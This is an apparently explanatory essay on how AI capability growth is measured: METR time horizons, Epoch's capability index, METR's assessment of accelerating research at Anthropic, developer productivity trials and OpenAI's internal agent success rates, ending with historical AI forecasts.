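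The models were also improving at these tasks. Faisal reports that METR placed Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while all models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has enough of these tasks to show that models are worse at them than at coding, but too few to estimate a doubling time.

Training probably explains part of the gap. Developers reward models for correct solutions to coding and maths problems, which a program can check millions of times. They can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. This also creates a problem for METR's main graph because, as the developer at METR notes, any task that a program can score could also be used for training. To keep its tests from overstating the models' abilities, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies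 do, with far less money.

### Which people, and how many

In 2026 the writer Nathan Witkin criticised METR for using unrealistic tasks and for timing too few people, who were not representative. METR did have few times, with about four attempts per task, and the people it hired were far from representative of programmers, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

It is harder to say whether this makes the horizons too long or too short. METR expects its times to be too long, since a professional who already knew the project would be faster. The best engineers at AI companies would also be faster. But METR leaves failed attempts out of the averages, which makes the times shorter. If two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third gives up after six, the recorded time is about two and a half hours. METR excludes failed attempts because people often failed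 for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these choices matter. METR's calculation treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead accounted for the variation between people, the small number of attempts and the tasks with only estimated times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If all the times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could be about two hours or about eleven and a half.

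The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, all the points on a logarithmic graph are too high by the same distance, and the slope doesn't change. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. This is a strong reply to Witkin on the rate of growth, but it doesn't show that any particular model's horizon is accurate, and METR's developer doesn't claim that it does. The developer considers the long-run slope the important result and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last record.

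Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious, because they can change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times for hard tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reported.

Estimated times raise the same concern. METR argues that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length should have little effect on the long-run trend. METR colleague Tom Cunningham countered that misjudging the times for long tasks could still distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

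Errors in the estimates of human working time could account for most of the latest measured progress while barely changing the long-run trend. Suppose that METR's estimates for the longest tasks were twice the real times, and that this doubled the measured horizon of Opus 4.6 but didn't affect earlier models. Correcting the error would reduce the number of doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 from 7.7 to 6.7, and raise the average doubling time only from about 4.5 months to 5.2. But the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, measured as 293 minutes to 719, would shrink from 1.3 doublings to 0.3. Human times in the November update are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal, so the same caution applies to its figures for the newest models.

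### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's own results support Witkin's other criticism, that the tasks are unrealistic. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which have more of the complications of real work. In a follow-up study, they also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it, since code can pass every automatic test and still be unfit to use.

METR responds that tidy tasks make the comparison fair, because the person and the agent start with the same information. It also acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most paid work. The defence is reasonable, but the measured time horizon is still likely to be longer than it would be for ordinary work.

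The trend would still hold for ordinary work if using tidy tasks lengthened every model's horizon by about the same factor. But developers can train models on tidy, checkable tasks much more easily than on messy ones, so the gap between horizons on the two kinds of task may widen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from measurements inside OpenAI and Google that this is happening.

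There may also be a selection effect. METR mostly builds tasks that current models fail but that models might manage within a year or two. It tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and AI, but designers looking for tasks that models will soon be able to do may pick the kinds of work at which AI is improving fastest.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Every time horizon depends on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. METR's formula makes the more precise assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours.

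Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that could bend but never fall and was the same for every system. A fuller version used item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. This version gives each task its own difficulty, which combines the difficulty expected from its human time, a part shared with its family of similar tasks, and a part specific to that task. It also accounts for repeated runs tending to succeed or fail together, as GPT-5's did.

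Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is little harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. A slightly better model can therefore cross most of this range at once, so its time horizon can jump with little change in ability. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and that a rise from 4 minutes to 15 may mean very little.

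To compare the methods fairly, they divided the data into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. Their fuller model predicted success better overall than the baseline, a version of METR's method that gives all systems the same slope β. The baseline itself beat METR's standard formula on eleven of twelve measures of accuracy.

This changes what the graph shows about 2023 and 2024. In version 1.1, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. That is about four doublings, three of them in the flat range. Those three probably took less improvement in ability than the doublings that followed. Horizons kept doubling at least as fast afterwards, which suggests that ability was then rising faster than before. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons measured in minutes have grown exponentially, and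 their result does not settle whether that growth will continue or flatten into an S-curve.

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, gives less support to human time as a measure of difficulty. A job's price should be a fair guide to how many hours an engineer would need, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's chance of success. METR's developer says the reason is still unclear. Price may be a poor guide to hours, or the link between human time and difficulty may be weaker outside METR's own tasks.

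Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing time horizons with a plot of human time against estimated difficulty, particularly as researchers add longer tasks. Their plot uses version 1.1 tasks, so it cannot show whether going from one-week to two-week tasks is as large a step for AI as going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

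## Indices that combine many benchmarks

A single benchmark can usually distinguish between models for only one to three years, and few models have been tested on the same set of benchmarks. The first version of GPT-4 scores 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that is almost too easy to measure its ability, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems that is far too hard.

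*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores are missing. Despite these gaps, the paper's method places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI uses the method to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Joining two tests into one scale

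The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Like METR's method for time horizons, this method uses no release dates.

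Three models in Epoch AI's data show how the joining works.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | no score |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | no score | 91% |

If both slopes are 1 and GSM8K's difficulty is set to zero, solving the formula for C − D gives ln(s/(1 − s)) for a score s. This puts Llama 2-70B at ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 and GPT-4o mini at 2.31. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4o mini is 2.59 below the test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 2.31 + 2.59 = 4.90. GPT-5 is 2.31 above that difficulty, at 7.21. Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but the scale puts them 6.4 units apart. It also separates GPT-4o mini from GPT-5, which both scored 91% but on different tests.

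The result depends on the slopes. If OTIS Mock AIME had a slope of 2 instead of 1, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o mini would shrink from 4.9 units to 2.45. Estimating the slope requires at least two models that took both tests, so that the gap between them on one test can be compared with the gap on the other. Epoch AI estimated the slopes from all its data and scored the three models at about 117, 126 and 150. The second gap is about 2.5 times the first, compared with 3.3 times if both slopes are 1 and 1.7 times if OTIS Mock AIME's slope is 2.

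### The meaning of ten points

The predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is multiplied by some factor and every slope is divided by it. Whoever builds the index therefore has to choose the zero point and the size of a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of an older test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, while Epoch AI fixes the values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

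Percentage differences therefore depend on the scale. GPT-5 would be 66% more capable than GPT-4 on the first scale and 19% more capable on the second. The ratio of one gap to another changes little between scales. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is 1.25 times its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first scale and 1.21 times on the second, though the two calculations used slightly different data.

In the index's statistical model, ten more points multiply a system's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. Real systems follow this only loosely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5 are spaced roughly ten points apart, and they scored 7%, 77% and 91% on OTIS Mock AIME. The odds of success rose 44-fold from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3-mini, but only threefold from o3-mini to GPT-5. A single score also can't fully describe a system. Claude models of that period, for example, were weaker at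 maths than their general scores implied. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second factor in the benchmark data, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with poor vision and maths.

The even spacing is also partly a choice. If every C were replaced with e^C and the formula adjusted to match, a straight trend line would become an exponential curve, but the predicted scores would stay the same, so there is no way to tell from the scores which version is right.

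### What can bend the line

The available benchmarks lean towards maths and reasoning, so a developer that improved only at those would rise too fast on the index. However, other choices of benchmark can give similar results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built an index from a different set and found a correlation of 0.95 with Epoch AI's index across 118 matched model versions. A high correlation is partly to be expected, since any sensible index will rank very weak models below very strong ones. The growth rates are better evidence that the indices agree. On the 93 versions used to compare them, the frontier rose 1.24 standard deviations a year on one index and 1.16 on the other.

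Weak overlap is a problem mainly at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the data barely show where those benchmarks' S-curves rise, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. New results can also change old scores. In one set of data from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2, but it was slightly behind in Epoch AI's later figures. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score ran from 159 to 166, which equals nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate.

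Developers can also train their models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far these models trail the leading closed models. Running its own evaluations protects Epoch AI against developers who publish only their best results, but not against those who train for the tests.

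A frontier line also follows whichever model is best at the time, so it bends upward when a company that has always improved faster overtakes a slower one, even if neither has changed pace. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in revenue, where total growth speeds up as fast-growing Anthropic becomes a larger share of the industry.

### One straight line or two

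To test whether progress has sped up, researchers fit one straight line to the frontier scores, then two lines that meet at a bend:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀).

Here t₀ is the date of the bend, b is the yearly gain before it and b + c is the yearly gain after it. The bent line has two more adjustable numbers than the straight line, so it always fits at least as well. Statisticians therefore use measures such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each adjustable number.

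Epoch AI applied this method to 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting bend was at 8 April 2024, with gains of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a 1.85-fold speed-up (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). The AIC favoured the bent line over a straight line by a factor of 13.5. But with only 17 data points, the usual small-sample correction reduces that factor to about 4, so the evidence for a speed-up is suggestive but not decisive.

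Ho and colleagues ran a similar search on their own version of the data and found a 1.95-fold speed-up, also from April 2024. They had first tested their method on artificial data with a constant rate of progress, where it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it as a warning to be checked against other evidence.

Some of that evidence came from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined maths index. Separate lines for models with and without reasoning training fitted these three best. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then progressed two to three times as fast. The jump may explain why the earlier analysis placed the bend five months before the first reasoning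 model. That analysis used two joined lines, which cannot show a jump, so a sudden gain in September 2024 would pull the bend earlier.

The fourth measure, an index built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. The index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover maths and programming, the fields that developers can train models on most directly.

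### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

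METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capability index, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

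This version of the index is hard for outsiders to check. A third-party profile of Epoch AI describes it as combining about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have results in both sets, so the scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. According to Globaia, METR's estimate is higher than the one Anthropic had published mainly because METR's also includes unreleased models.

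*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration that began in late 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more at the start. Readers cannot assess this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence could support several interpretations.

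### A feedback loop, a single gain or a quirk of the scale

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. If half of progress comes from more compute and half from better methods, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra also allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly tenfold, close to the 12-fold boost that Anthropic staff report informally. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

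The argument magnifies any error in its starting point. Under the same assumptions, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 implies a boost to researchers of 2.6-fold to 25-fold.

If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the effect compounds. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors. He stresses that METR found no clear bottleneck, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could still appear.

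The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. The 2024 speed-up occurred in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's pace of improvement also roughly doubled, but in late 2025. Since each company has doubled its pace once, Anthropic's speed-up may reflect the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, a year later.

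Epoch AI's public scores fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's rose by about 15 points a year from its first reasoning models to GPT-5, then by about 17 a year up to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. These rates are rough because they compare only a few record-setting models. But OpenAI's researchers have capable coding agents too, and if such agents were the main cause of the acceleration, OpenAI's rate should have risen more than it did.

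A jump may also explain part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a sudden gain from Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's evidence counts against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration would considerably weaken Cotra's calculation.

Some of the acceleration could come from the scale itself, because the data do not determine its spacing. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. However, changing the spacing cannot change which of two models ranks higher, and on Epoch AI's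 index Anthropic went from trailing OpenAI in 2025 to narrowly leading it in June 2026, so their relative pace did change in some way, at least on the skills these benchmarks test.

The case for AI as the main cause therefore depends largely on METR's judgement of evidence that outsiders cannot see. Future scores could help tell the explanations apart. Anthropic's line should keep getting steeper if the effect compounds, but stay straight at its new slope if the cause was a single gain from better training.

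## Observations of AI in real work

Benchmarks measure what AI can do on prepared tasks, not whether it saves people time on their ordinary work. A randomised trial is the most direct way to test that. METR ran one in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

### The developer trial

Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. The tasks typically took an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

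The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39% longer. Even after the trial, they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%. Surveys in which people estimate their own time savings therefore deserve some suspicion.

The trial randomly assigned when developers could use AI, so they couldn't save it for the tasks that suited it, which would have made it look more helpful than it was. Unless it was due to chance, the slowdown was real for these people, projects and tools. But the sixteen developers were unusual in being experts on code they knew intimately, so the trial could not show how AI affected beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

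Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks, so the same organisation measured impressive ability and a slowdown at nearly the same time. The two results are compatible because the horizon compares the model with people who are new to a task and counts any solution that passes the scoring program, while the developers in the trial already knew their code and had to meet their projects' standards. The developers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, which a benchmark score doesn't include.

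METR began a second study in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up, but calls the trial method unreliable because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up.

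Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds from the study four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is about 8%. Random assignment can't correct this, since it applies only to the tasks that people submit.

Many developers had also started running several agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and all three finish, the developer has completed three tasks, but each took an hour by the clock. Time per task therefore doesn't measure productivity when agents run in parallel. The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and nobody has an equally clean estimate for those of late 2026.

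### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

The maintainers of a software project decide which changes go into it. Besides working code, they may look for documentation, tests for the change and a style that others can follow.

In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the human-written tests on 38% of them, but none of the changes that METR reviewed could be merged into the project without more work. In a larger METR study published in March 2026, four maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

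The maintainers approved only 68% of the original human fixes, even though the projects had already accepted them. METR adjusted its figure of about half for this. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor normally would. The study shows that a SWE-bench score overstates how much finished work a model produces on its own, but many of the rejected changes may have needed only one round of revision.

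Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built this stricter standard into FrontierCode 2.0, which it launched on 27 October 2026. The benchmark grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, but the two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so the gap does not measure the effect of stricter grading alone.

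### Records from inside the AI companies

AI companies can observe far more work than any trial can. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analysed the tasks its research staff gave coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those are probably messier than average, so the published success rates may be too high for the work as a whole.

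Success generally rose between January and July, but people often had to help. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. On 18 November, OpenAI published new figures that counted only tasks completed without intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the change over seven months.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
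|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks only because the intern works under human direction. A reader who knew only the announcement would probably expect agents to need less help than they do.

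Other numbers in these posts measure how much staff use AI rather than how well it works. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI also estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of public users of Codex, its coding agent, asked it for a task that would take a person over an hour. That figure includes users whose requests Codex didn't complete.

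One of the more persuasive observations in the September post doesn't rely on a classifier. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Staff seem to have been getting useful answers from agents, but logs and anecdotes like this have no comparison group, so they can't show how much the agents sped up research.

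### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

Naam used company data to argue that the best-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam compared the length of internal tasks that models complete with 80% success to the length implied by the same models' benchmark results. The benchmark length was 33 times the internal length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Google's internal figure came from the October 2026 model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

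A second comparison used the benchmark trend for the best model available on 1 September, which gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare like with like. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, gave ratios of 111 and 114. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the benchmark trend implied.

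Whether AI can do a task depends on more than how long the task takes a person. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why AI had not taken over writing emails, most of which take far less than an hour. Ho's answer was that a good reply often depends on earlier conversations and the sender's preferences, information the model lacks. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people scored about 73% and typically needed under two minutes per task, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%. An analysis based on chess, by contrast, would have suggested that computers of the early 1990s could do tasks that take people hours or days.

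The rates in the table above allow a rough check on Naam's figures. The check treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and applies METR's formula, in which each doubling of human time lowers the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount. In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for the shorter group and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for the longer one. Their natural logarithms are −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling lowers the logarithm by 0.46. An 80% success rate requires a logarithm of 1.39, which is 1.55 higher than for the 2.8-hour tasks. Reaching it takes 1.55/0.46, or about 3.4, halvings of the task length, so the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes.

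This is close to Naam's 12 minutes, although it comes from extending a line through two points well beyond the data. The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, roughly 18 times as long. The gap remains large at 50%, but the choice of 80% makes the internal figure look much smaller.

### How much of the gap the objections explain

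Naam's benchmark figures are time horizons converted from models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, not direct measurements. The horizon doubles with roughly every five index points, so an uncertainty of seven points in a score becomes a factor of 2.6 in hours. The figures also depend on the conversion holding for models beyond the range where METR could measure horizons well.

METR's later measurements suggest that the conversion isn't badly wrong. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its success falls with task length at the rate assumed in the earlier GPT-5 example, its 80% horizon is about eight hours. Multiplying an internal horizon of 12 minutes by Naam's ratio of 33 gives 6.6 hours. The two figures are close enough that most of the gap would remain if a direct measurement replaced the conversion.

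Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. Staff may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or to implement an idea that can't work. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests, but real work includes many of them. If 20% of internal tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not succeed on more than 80%. The following table applies the same calculation to March and October, first with all tasks and then with only the possible ones. It assumes that a fifth of tasks were impossible in both months and at both task lengths.

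| Horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all tasks | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, all tasks | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, possible tasks only | 1 hour 12 minutes | 4 hours 8 minutes | 4 months |
| 80%, possible tasks only | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The 20% figure is invented, and Naam's own growth comparison covers June to October rather than these seven months. Still, the table shows that the claim of slow growth depends heavily on the success threshold and on whether impossible tasks are included. With all tasks included, the 80% horizon doubles every 19 months, while the 50% horizon doubles every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6. Removing the impossible tasks cuts the 80% horizon's doubling time to six months.

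The objection is weaker against Naam's claim about the size of the gap. The change from 16 minutes to 44 explains a factor of less than three in a 33-fold gap. The 80% horizon would rise to about two and a half hours only if 40% of the tasks were impossible.

Another part of the gap may come from whose working time each measure uses. METR's scale uses the times of newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve the same issues in METR's own software. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long "a human" would take. If that human is a researcher who already knows the project, a 12-minute internal task could be a task of one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

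Benchmarks give little support to another explanation critics suggested to Naam, that Anthropic may be far enough ahead of OpenAI and Google to account for the difference. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points on the capability index. That is nearly two years of progress at the rate Epoch AI measured, but Anthropic's lead in June was narrow.

Anthropic's internal figures can't settle the matter because they measure the share of work Claude leads rather than the length of tasks, so they can't be plotted on Naam's chart. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail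 than OpenAI.

### Which tasks people hand over

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's staff chose different work for their agents in October than in March. OpenAI acknowledges that better models and better choices of task could both explain the rise in success. Monitoring training runs, at which agents succeed most often, was among the categories that grew notably between January and August. For example, if staff handed over only monitoring and serving code, at the success rates above, raising monitoring's share from 30% to 50% would lift overall success from 41% to 52% with no change in the models.

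The bias can also understate progress. As people come to trust agents, they may give them harder and vaguer jobs, which lowers the success rate even while the models improve. Some of the work may also be hard to score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace goals often change partway through a project, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. If a person steps in because the goal has changed, the agent's success would also count as assisted.

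OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving its October models a sample of the tasks from March. That would combine the realism of the logs with the fixed tasks of a benchmark. To learn how much time the agents save, it would also need something like METR's trial, in which staff did randomly chosen tasks without AI. Few researchers would welcome that now. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's staff to have frontier agents for three months. That is a strong preference, but it doesn't measure time saved, and the developers in METR's trial were also confident that AI was helping them.

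### From faster tasks to faster research

Even a reliable measure of time saved per task would not show how much faster a whole project goes. Suppose a ten-day project consists of five days of writing code and five of choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. If agents make the coding five times faster, the project takes six days, which is 1.7 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would still take five days. For this reason, OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate, and does not expect research to speed up in proportion to its figures for agent use.

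Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although agents were automating some components. METR found a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which may reflect a real difference between the companies. However, METR's main published measure was progress on benchmarks, while Google DeepMind assessed the research process as a whole. OpenAI's interviews suggest where that process still depends on people. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement and said that humans had come up with the ideas sampled from the development of GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex had helped to produce key insights about the first stage of training.

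## Past extrapolations checked against what happened

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the Logic Theorist's creators, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The date of the theorem depends on which result counts as important. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra about sixty years old. If that result is too minor, the prediction was not met until the 2020s, and perhaps not until the proofs of 2026.

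Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation. In 1985, at the end of Simon's twenty years, the leading commercial AI systems were expert systems such as XCON, which could only configure computer orders.

These forecasts came before anyone had a measured trend to extend. Simon and Newell had watched programs go from nothing to proving textbook theorems in a couple of years, and they expected the same methods to keep working on bigger problems. If the doubtful rating of 800 for a 1957 chess program was accurate, programs needed to gain about 190 points a year to reach a champion's level of roughly 2,700 in ten years. They later gained about 50 a year. Even a more careful forecaster in 1957 could not have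 worked this out, because a single rating doesn't show a rate of improvement.

### Brain-sized computers

In the 1980s and 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both plotted on a logarithmic axis how much computing power $1,000 would buy, then extended the line until it reached the level of a human brain.

Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain from the retina, whose function engineers understood fairly well. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second and, in 1998, expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. Kurzweil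 multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020.

Moravec's hardware forecast came true on time. In 2022 Nvidia sold a graphics card for $1,599 (less than $1,000 in 1997 dollars) that could perform about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. The same card was about 240 times too slow for Kurzweil's target. Computing power per dollar of AI chips has recently doubled every 1.7 years, and at that rate closing the gap would take about 13 years.

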